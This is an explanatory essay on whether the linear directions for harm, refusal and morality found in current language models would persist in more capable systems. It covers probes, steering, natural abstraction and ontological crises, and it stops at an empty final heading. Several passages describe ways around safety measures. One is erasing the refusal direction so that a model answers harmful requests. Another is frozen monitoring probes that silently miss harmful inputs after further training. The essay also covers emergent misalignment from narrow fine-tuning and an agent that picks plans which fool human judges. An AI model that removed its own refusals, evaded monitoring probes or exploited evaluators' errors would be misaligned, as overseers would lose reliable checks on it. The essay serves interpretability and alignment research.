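# Whether simple value representations in today's AI models will persist in more capable systems

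## What value directions are and what it would mean for them to persist

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, answer questions and decline some requests. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For many concepts, the activations shift along one line as the concept becomes more present in the text. Researchers have found such lines for factual truth, harm, fairness, loyalty and a model's own tendency to refuse.

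The directions for harm and moral wrongness interest researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose aims agree with human values. If a network trained only to predict text develops a compact representation of right and wrong, human values may be easier for machines to acquire than many of these researchers feared. But most of the measurements come from chat models, and developers now also train models with heavy reinforcement learning and as agents that act over many steps. Nobody knows yet whether the representations would persist through such training in systems whose model of the world is richer than ours, partly because "persist" can mean several things.

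### Reading a concept from activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network carries a vector of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to this vector instead of replacing it. The vector is the residual stream. With $h_{\ell,t}$ for its value at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the update is

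$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \text{attention}_{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}_{\ell,t}$$

where the attention term brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP term (for multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already there.

To find the direction for a concept, a researcher collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five "moral foundations" of a well-known psychological theory. For a set $A$ of scenarios about one foundation and a contrast set $B$, the difference in means is

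$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h^{(j)}$$

Once $v$ has length 1, the product $v \cdot h$ gives any new text a score along the direction.

A probe is a small classifier that does the same job with fitted weights. Most are logistic regressions, which estimate the probability that a text is harmful as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $w$ plays the part of the direction, and $b$ fixes the threshold. The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

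$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-)$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still misclassify every harmful text if its threshold is set wrong. A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting something other than the intended concept. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted harm probes that were close to perfect on requests from familiar sources. When the same probes were tested on harmful requests and harmless ones written to look harmful, all from new sources, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.93, depending on the model.

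Cosine similarity compares two directions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the cosine expected by chance at 0.012 for OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. But real activations are concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and at the token just before the model's answer, unrelated directions can reach a cosine of 0.41 by chance. A cosine therefore means little without the chance level for the place where it was measured.

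Probes and cosines only observe. Steering intervenes: while the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and watches what happens to the output. Subtracting the component along $v$ altogether, $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, erases the direction. When Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along the five foundation directions, answers to a moral questionnaire moved roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. A successful push establishes that the direction can affect behaviour. Whether the model relies on it when nobody is pushing is a further matter.

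### What makes a representation simple

Refusal is the best-known case of a simple representation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, erasing one direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability or information. Steering with any of these directions, though, gave much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much.

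A value representation is simple, in the sense used here, if one or a few directions are enough to read the concept with a linear probe and to shift the related behaviour by steering. Subtracting one average activation from another gives a single vector for any concept, so finding a direction does not show that the representation is simple. The refusal result was striking because removing a single vector also removed the behaviour.

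Dimension counts also need careful interpretation because they depend on the method of counting. Reblitz-Richardson builds a "moral subspace" for OLMo-3 from three datasets, with one direction per dataset, and reports an effective rank of 3, the highest possible for three directions. Covering 90% of the variation across individual pairs of moral and neutral texts takes 385 dimensions, about a tenth of the whole space. A subspace that large is useless, because random directions also fall largely inside it. So "low-dimensional" describes a summary of moral content that happens to work well, and is weaker evidence of how much moral content the network holds.

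Yu and colleagues found separable directions for all five moral foundations in every model they tested, which they count as evidence against psychological theories that reduce morality to harm. The separation is modest, however. On Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, the lowest AUROC they report for models trained only to predict text is 0.55, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

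### Harm, refusal and moral judgment

People often use "the safety direction" or "the goodness direction" to refer to at least three different things, which differ in the examples that define them and in the token at which researchers read them. In a chat model's input, the software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. These tokens are the end of the chat template, and they mark the start of the assistant's turn.

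| Direction | Positive examples | Negative examples | Where researchers read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Requests for help with embezzling from an employer | Requests for help with managing the employer's funds honestly | Last token of the request |
| Refusal | Requests the model refuses | Requests the model answers | Template tokens just before the answer |
| Moral judgment | Cases where the model is about to disapprove | Cases where it is about to approve | Template tokens just before the answer |

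The moral subspace is a fourth object, and it comes from stories rather than requests. For example, one story has a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the contrasting story has a driver who waits behind a cyclist at a light.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two representations by examining the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. Harmful requests that the model answered clustered with other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but with accepted requests at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally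 didn't change the "No", although it did make the model refuse the requests when the question wasn't added.

This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, at least in the models Zhao and colleagues tested. Results from newer models are mixed. When Reblitz-Richardson ran the harm half of the test on them, the push along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an apparent effect disappeared once the push was matched in size to a random control.

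The direction for moral judgment is also distinct from the one for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the two at 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B, each below what unrelated directions can reach by chance at that token (though only narrowly for Qwen). Such results can depend heavily on the choice of token. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the cosine between harm and refusal is 0.977 when both directions come from the end of the request, but 0.49 when they come from the model's written reasoning. The two contrasts use largely the same requests at the end-of-request position, so the agreement there is close to a tautology.

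### From compact directions to learnable values

The idea that a model might learn human values just by learning to predict its data is older than these measurements. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth asked whether a sufficiently powerful unsupervised learner, one that only models its data, would "learn human values", and put about 10% on the whole path from there to aligned AI. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, later provided evidence for the idea. It reports that judgments of human wellbeing could be read from models trained on text alone, about as accurately as an older model, BERT-large, predicted them (74.6%) after training on a whole dataset of such judgments. Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives a reason to expect this. Millidge argues that the values people debate are largely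 linguistic concepts, held in a web of associations that culture shapes, and that a language model learns the same web.

Evidence from misaligned models persuaded more people. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it broadly malicious, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo (2025) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models' misalignment directions had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8, and erasing one model's direction also repaired the others. To some readers, this suggested that very different training data all activate a single general representation of bad conduct.

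The argument then has three steps. First, present models represent right and wrong compactly. Second, this compactness means that values are easy to learn. Third, more capable models are better learners, so they will have the representation too, and developers will only need to direct behaviour towards it.

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* attaches numbers to the second step. It uses a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on how many demonstrations a learner needs in order to match an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features:

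$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the expert plans, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. With a horizon of about 100 steps, 10% error and 95% confidence, learning from 1,000 features requires about 21 billion demonstrations, while learning from 10 features requires about 120 million, or about 175 times fewer.

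A commenter under the post cited the misalignment results as support. Another replied that a language model presumably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" as well, yet nobody could convey what an elephant is to an alien by sending one number, because the number is useful only to a mind that already has the concept. This reply seems right, and it applies to the bound too, because the bound takes the $k$ features as given and counts only the examples needed to weight them. The first commenter then fell back on a looser limit, that whatever goodness is to an 8-billion-parameter model, it fits into about 8 gigabytes along with everything else the model has learned.

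The elephant reply shows that a concept represented by few directions need not have a short description. But it doesn't answer another version of the argument. Language models reliably learn about elephants from text, and if they learn about cruelty in the same way, they already have the concept, however long its full description would be. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* gives this version some support. Wynn and colleagues trained agents on simple choice tasks with rewards taken from human value judgments, and found that agents whose representations were more like people's could learn and explore those values more safely.

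A more capable model is often a new network trained from scratch, so it has to form the value representation again. It must then keep that representation through post-training, which is all the training that follows text prediction, including reinforcement learning. Good results on current chat models are relevant to whether later models will form the representation, provided those models still start from human text. If post-training becomes much longer and rewards different things, these results offer little evidence about whether the representation will survive it.

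### Four senses of persistence

A concept can persist in four senses. It stays readable if a new probe fitted to the changed model can still separate the examples by that concept. It stays in the same direction if the new direction has a high cosine similarity with the old one. It stays in use if it still affects what the model does. It keeps its reference if it still picks out the same things in the world, including things outside the test set. Each of the last three can fail even when all those before it hold.

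A residual stream with only two numbers can illustrate how readability relates to direction. Suppose harmless requests average (0, 0), harmful requests average (2, 0), and every request lies within 0.05 of its class average. The difference in means points along the first axis, and the natural threshold is halfway, at 1. A researcher freezes a probe with this direction and threshold. Further training then rotates the harmful average around the origin by an angle $\theta$, keeping its length at 2, while the harmless requests stay where they were. The frozen probe's output for the harmful average is then $2\cos\theta$.

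At a cosine of 0.757, the harmful average has moved to (1.51, 1.31). The frozen probe reads 1.51, which is above the threshold, so there is no sign of a problem. Reblitz-Richardson measured a turn of this size, about 40 degrees, in OLMo-3's moral subspace. At a cosine of 0.453, the average is at (0.91, 1.78), and the probe reads 0.91, which is below the threshold, so it misses every harmful request. The probe starts to fail at a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees. A probe refitted on the changed model reads 2 in both cases and separates the classes perfectly.

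Even the failed probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, so its AUROC is 1, and lowering the threshold to about 0.45 would mend it. Real classes are more spread out, and then turning costs some of the ranking as well. If the scatter around each average is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the figures become:

| Cosine between old and new direction | Frozen probe: average score on harmful requests | Frozen probe: harmful requests missed | Frozen probe: AUROC | Refit probe: AUROC |
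|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.757 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 0.453 | 0.91 | 57% | 0.900 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 98% | 0.500 | 0.998 |

A probe's threshold can fail even when the direction has not turned. If both averages moved 1.5 to the left, the direction between them would stay the same, with a cosine of exactly 1, but the frozen probe would score harmful requests at 0.5 and miss them all. Cao and colleagues also found real fine-tuned models in which the ranking held but the threshold no longer worked.

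If a value direction rotates during further training, the change matters a great deal to anyone monitoring the model with a frozen probe, but it may not affect the model's behavior at all. Suppose the model refuses whenever $w \cdot h$ exceeds 1, where $w$ is a vector of internal weights and $h$ is the vector of activations. If training applies the same rotation $R$ to both, then $(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$, and every decision stays the same. The argument about learnable values therefore requires the model to use the value direction, but the direction doesn't have to stay fixed.

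A model can stop acting on a value direction even if its activations still separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly. If training shrinks the same model's weights from $w = (1, 0)$ to $(0.4, 0)$ without changing the activations, harmful requests remain at $(2, 0)$ and the frozen probe still reads 2, but $w \cdot h$ is now 0.8 and the model complies. This closely resembles the cases in which Zhao and colleagues saw chat models answer harmful requests.

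Testing whether a model uses a direction requires a more precise intervention than steering. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3, copied parts of the activations from one request into the other, and measured how far the model's internal readings for refusal and moral judgment shifted to match. As the copied part grew from one moral direction to 16, the share of the full effect on judgment rose from 5% to 66%. The share for refusal levelled off at about a quarter, roughly what the harm direction achieves alone. Most of the moral content that shapes judgment in OLMo-3 therefore seems to play little part in refusal, although with 42 pairs the overall difference between the two is not statistically reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal draws on moral content about as broadly as judgment does.

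Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, make the same distinction in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that the misalignment results are mildly good news, but argue that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, and that nobody knows how to train an AI to robustly pursue one chosen concept out of the many it has.

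Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the direction represents goodness in the first place. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite an exchange in which Llama 2, an earlier chat model, declined to explain how to gut a fish, saying that this was unethical. A model that objects to gutting fish as well as to poisoning would still agree on most test questions with a person who objects only to poisoning. A direction may also fail to match its label. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a line fitted to separate true answers from false ones can end up sorting some of them the wrong way round.

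The two-number model can also show a loss of reference if we add a kind of request that people would call harmful on reflection but that appears in no test set. An example is a request for help with a plan that would injure a great many people very slightly. Before further training, the model places this request at (2, 0) with the other harmful requests. Afterwards, it places the request at (0, 0) and helps with the plan. The labelled examples have not moved, so the frozen probe, the refit probe, the cosine and the refusal rate on the test set are all unchanged. To detect the change, someone would have to think of the case and decide what the right answer is, which gets harder as a system's categories become finer than the ones people use.

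## Theoretical arguments about whether capable models would keep human moral categories

Measurements of today's models cannot settle what a system with much finer categories than ours would do, so much of the debate is theoretical. It makes sense to start with why models form moral directions, because a representation is more likely to persist if its original cause is still present.

### Why concepts become directions

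During pretraining, a language model gets credit for one thing, the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved that in a simplified model of text this is enough to turn concepts into directions. In their model, a text carries a list of yes-or-no concepts such as royalty and gender. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, and filling in gender gives "king" or "queen". The network represents a context $x$ by a vector $f(x)$ and a token $y$ by a vector $g(y)$, and predicts

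$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

The odds of "king" against "queen" then depend only on $f(x) \cdot (g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen}))$. When the context settles gender, one of the two words should get a probability near zero, so this product has to become very large or very negative. The difference vector in effect becomes a classifier of contexts by gender, and so does the difference between "man" and "woman". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, pulls both vectors towards the solution that separates the contexts by the widest margin, so they end up parallel. Their shared direction is the gender direction.

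In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues found that these vectors were less closely aligned in LLaMA-2, a real language model. Their proof also covers only part of the training problem, and it assumes that a token reveals the value of every concept, which real words don't do.

This explains why a concept that matters for prediction is represented as a line, but not why truth or wrongness should matter for prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that truth matters because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were distributed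 at random.

To see what a network does with such a pattern, they trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject, another attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that notices a mismatch in the first pair can stop betting on the correct answer in the second. When there are many possible attributes, the loss it saves per sequence is the entropy of $\rho$:

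$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The reduction in loss is a full bit if half the sequences are true, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. That small reduction was still enough for the network to develop a linear truth direction. At 99%, the network memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, and the direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500. It eventually appeared even at 99.9%.

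The network learns vectors for a subject and its correct attribute that point in roughly opposite directions. When attention averages the two, a correct pair nearly cancels and an incorrect pair leaves a longer vector. The normalisation layer that follows rescales both results, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect and makes the network more confident after a true pair than after a false one. Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, shows similar behaviour in its outputs. It assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct answer to a factual prompt after two false sentences than after two true ones, and steering along the truth direction raised the probability again.

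The reasoning extends fairly naturally to moral concepts, though neither group studied them. A cruel act early in a story makes resentment, apology or punishment more likely later, so a network that tracks wrongness will predict the rest of the story better. If moral directions form for this reason, they represent what the training text treats as wrong. The truth direction has the same limitation, because the "true" attribute in the toy world is the one that usually follows the subject.

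The incentive to represent human moral categories comes from predicting text. Foreseeing that a betrayed character will be angry doesn't help a model earn reward in reinforcement learning for passing software tests. It doesn't reduce the reward either, so the direction may remain until a more useful feature competes for the same weights. The closest thing to a test is a variant in which Ravfogel and colleagues removed all false sequences and let the network learn where to attend. The network soon attended only to the current token, and information about the earlier pair disappeared from the position where the prediction is made. But tracking truth had never improved that network's predictions, and a model trained first with that incentive and then without it could behave differently.

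On this account, representations of truth should persist better than representations of morality under training on mathematics and code, because an error in one step still predicts errors in later steps. Moral wrongness predicts very little there, though it would become useful again to an agent that has to negotiate with customers or work with colleagues. Jiang's half of the explanation applies more easily to reinforcement learning, because the model still chooses tokens through the same formula and gradient descent still adjusts it. The concepts that distinguish good moves from bad ones should therefore still tend to become directions, although the reward determines which concepts those are.

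### Natural abstraction

The most ambitious argument for convergence is based on the physical world rather than on text. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that the world itself favours certain concepts. For example, predicting what a sled will do at the bottom of a hill doesn't require the position of every atom in it, because a few numbers, such as its speed, contain nearly all the information that matters at a distance. The hypothesis consists of three claims: most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, human concepts are largely these summaries, and a wide variety of minds would arrive at about the same ones. If all three hold, a capable AI would anyway have concepts for the things people care about.

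Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this into a theorem. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them by different hidden variables. Bob's variable $\Lambda_B$ accounts for everything that links the observations, so that once its value is known, $X_1$ says nothing more about $X_2$. Alice's variable $\Lambda_A$ is redundant, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work it out. It follows that Bob's variable determines Alice's:

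$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda_B \ \text{ and } \ H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) = 0$$

Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty left about $A$ once $B$ is known. The result holds because everything the two observations share, including $\Lambda_A$, has to pass through $\Lambda_B$. Temperature is the standard example, because any sizeable portion of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature of the rest. The result is robust to small errors in the conditions. Without redundancy, Alice has no guarantee, since Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable.

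Some moral facts seem to meet the condition. Suppose a victim's letters and the culprit's bank records would each be enough to show that a betrayal happened. Any model that fully explains why the letters and the records fit together must then represent the betrayal in some form, however strange its other categories are. A plan that injures a great many people very slightly does not meet the condition, because no single victim's record would reveal it.

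The theorem also does not guarantee a linear direction, because "determines" allows any function, including one that no linear probe could compute. And it requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions about the shared observations, which is a demanding condition when one of them predicts far better than the other.

A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised the most important doubt about values, which is that the concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" depends heavily on human social instincts and the evolutionary accidents that produced them. The commenter also gave the best answer to this doubt, which is that if sufficiently influential agents use a concept, it becomes important for predicting the world, whatever its origin. For example, people write contracts to guard against betrayal, and they go to court and hold lifelong grudges over it,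 so representing the concept should help a system predict what they do.

Another commenter doubted that even people converge on the same concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists struggled to understand what they meant. Some thought the third island was an emergency harbour, although it can be entirely imaginary. The navigators and anthropologists had human brains and the same ocean, but their methods of navigation differed. An AI's methods and tasks may differ from ours by much more.

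One reply in defence of the hypothesis is that natural concepts are discrete. On this view, a mind may lack a concept entirely, as islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two minds won't have slightly different versions of the same concept. If this were true of moral concepts, an AI that had roughly our concept of betrayal would have exactly ours. The main evidence for this view is that people learn words from few examples. That is decent evidence for "snow", but it seems weaker for moral concepts, because people who have all learned the word "fair" still disagree about which wages are fair.

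### Do networks converge in practice?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related and measurable claim that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They attribute this convergence to three pressures. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

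They also worked out an idealised case. Imagine that images and sentences are both complete records of the same events. A network that learns to tell which observations occur close together in time will place observations $a$ and $b$ so that

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends on the events and not on whether the network saw pictures or text, so both networks arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences are not complete records. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and very hard to photograph. Many moral concepts have the same problem.

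Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured the overlap. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that is a lot or a little.

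Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures show similarity between unrelated representations when the networks are wide and the samples are few. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to find the chance level, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between CKA, a measure of similarity across the whole space, and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. Networks therefore seem to agree increasingly on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

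Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement between vision and language models is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and may be only vaguely related to it. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that work in the same medium kept an overlap of at least 0.35 as the collection grew. Vision and language models group items into similar broad kinds but arrange the details within each kind differently. For recent language models, gains on reasoning benchmarks no longer bring the predicted gains in agreement with vision models.

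None of these experiments measured moral concepts, but they suggest that systems that learn from quite different data might well share the broad distinction between hurting and helping. Such systems would probably differ on the fine distinctions that difficult moral questions depend on, such as what counts as consent. Language models from different families do agree closely on fine detail (Koepke and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), but those models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system that gets most of its knowledge elsewhere.

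Models can also appear to share an understanding when they only share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but networks evidently don't need to have learned anything to score highly. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer.

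The result closest to values comes from *SharedSAE* (2026), which used a sparse autoencoder to fit one dictionary of features to four language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. For 88 of the 90 features examined, one description fitted all four models. A targeted search also found a shared feature for valence, the difference between good and bad, that works across languages. Steering with the same feature moved every model towards the same concept. This is evidence that language models converge on some representation of good and bad. However, *SharedSAE* cautions that two models may attach a feature to similar contexts but use the information differently when they predict.

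Huh and colleagues themselves doubt that special-purpose systems would converge, because a narrow task may reward shortcuts that have little to do with reality. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues in response that the variety of tasks drives convergence, and can do so even when energy and computing power are limited. This argument extends to moral concepts only if some of the tasks depend on them. An agent could train on thousands of different engineering problems without meeting one in which it matters whether somebody gave consent.

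### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

The arguments for convergence mostly compare finished systems. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) instead asks what happens to a single agent's goals when it changes its mind about what the world contains. He defines an agent's ontology as its model of its environment, and its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in that model. If the agent replaces the model, the old states are gone and the goal may no longer mean anything. For example, an agent might want to keep a room at a certain temperature and understand temperature as the movement of atoms. Its goal becomes unclear if it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

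De Blanc's proposal is to find a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to those of the old, and to value each new state by the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

The map from new states to old ones is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. A search program chooses this map together with one in the opposite direction. It looks for the pair that lets either model stand in for the other as accurately as possible, both in what happens after each action and in what the agent sees.

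In de Blanc's example, an agent's model of a corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map de Blanc's program found from the new model to the old one matches each end to the same end, the second place to the second, and the fourth to the third. It splits the new middle place between the old second place, with a probability of 0.503, and the old third place, with a probability of 0.496.

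The first row of the table shows de Blanc's result. The second row applies his map to a goal he didn't consider, which is to stand one place short of the right end.

| Original goal | Place 1 (left end) | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand one place short of the right end | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly. An agent with the other goal would now count the middle of the corridor as half a success, although the middle is two steps from the end. The results differ because the agent's sensors detect the ends, so both models have to match there, but the places between look identical and the agent can distinguish them only by its theory. Translating the new model's middle place into the old model and back gives the same place with a probability of only 0.28.

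Moral concepts differ in how much a model needs them to predict what people see. Any model of the world that predicts this will have to account for a broken arm, but it may not need a concept of exploitation.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests writing the goal as a description, which the agent then matches to objects in whatever model it learns. This avoids translating between two models, but the description has to pick out the right objects in a model that the person writing it has never seen.

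A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues more optimistically that a concept can refer to a thing without containing a full theory of it, so the concept survives when the theory changes. When people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned something new about trees rather than concluding that the things in the forest had never been trees. This is convincing for trees, which exist independently of people's theories about them. It works less well for a concept whose boundaries people drew for a purpose. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, nothing in that concept of ownership decided whether an owner could forbid a flight at 10,000 metres. The law changed so that owners could not, which kept most of what ownership was for and made air travel possible. An AI that had to extend "harm"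 or "consent" to a situation nobody had imagined would also need a purpose to guide it, and the extension would depend on whose purpose that was.

The problem is less severe for a neural network than for de Blanc's agent. A network has no separate utility function written in terms of old states. Its model of the world changes gradually, and its value direction changes with it. Training examples that involve the moral concept can also keep the network applying it to the right cases. De Blanc's corridor example is therefore more relevant to cases that no training example covers.

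### Modelling a judgment and optimising it

The researcher Leo Gao thinks that language models don't learn quite the right concepts in the first place. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, he considers a person who sorts objects into trees and other things. A system will predict this person better if it models how they sort, mistakes included, so its concept of a tree has to include fakes good enough to fool them. There may also be a concept of what is really a tree, roughly what the person would accept after unlimited study of biology. Gao doubts that this ideal is well defined, and it predicts the person's behaviour less well than their actual method does. Training on human text therefore favours the fallible way of sorting.

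For most purposes, what is good and what humans judge to be good hardly differ. The difference matters when an agent searches for the option that scores best. Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans. Human judgment is accurate on 9,990 of them and gives each at most 9 points out of 10. The other ten are worthless, but humans would give them all 10 points. A perfect model of human judgment is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, which few tests would detect, but an agent that uses it to pick the highest-scoring plan will pick a worthless one every time.

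Gao also expects the problem to grow as models become more capable, because their own categories will move further from human ones. Chris Olah similarly conjectures that networks become harder to interpret again once they pass human ability. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene. The person may understand that you want to know whether there is really a tree, but finding the tree among the molecules still takes a lot of work, and a network will not have learned to do it unless its training required it.

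A commenter objected that future models will learn by acting in the world with a human giving feedback, and so will have to connect human words to real things. Gao answered that this human can be fooled. If the human approves a papier-mâché tree, training rewards the model for producing one. This answer seems right, but its importance depends on how often the human is fooled, and better tools for checking would make that rarer. Another commenter asked whether the fallible concept might be good enough for an AI that only helps people build its successor and doesn't optimise very hard. Gao found that plausible. He was arguing against the claim that having human concepts somewhere inside a vastly superhuman system is enough for things to go well.

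Gao also discusses Collin Burns's argument that the real concept should be easy to specify. Suppose a network contains a million candidate directions, one of which represents what is actually true rather than what people believe. Each answer to a yes-or-no question that people can't yet settle, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true (one of Gao's examples), would rule out about half the candidates, so about twenty answers would be enough to find the right one. Gao accepts that the concept may be simple in this sense, but points out that a short specification can require an enormous computation, whose result may be very hard for a network to learn. The argument is also weaker for moral concepts, because philosophers disagree about whether every moral question has an answer, as a mathematical conjecture does even before anyone knows it.

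Gao says that much of his remaining optimism rests on the possibility that some abstractions are universal enough for even a very strange system to translate easily from its own categories to what people really mean. This is close to Wentworth's hypothesis, although Gao starts from the opposite position.

### What would follow if natural abstraction failed

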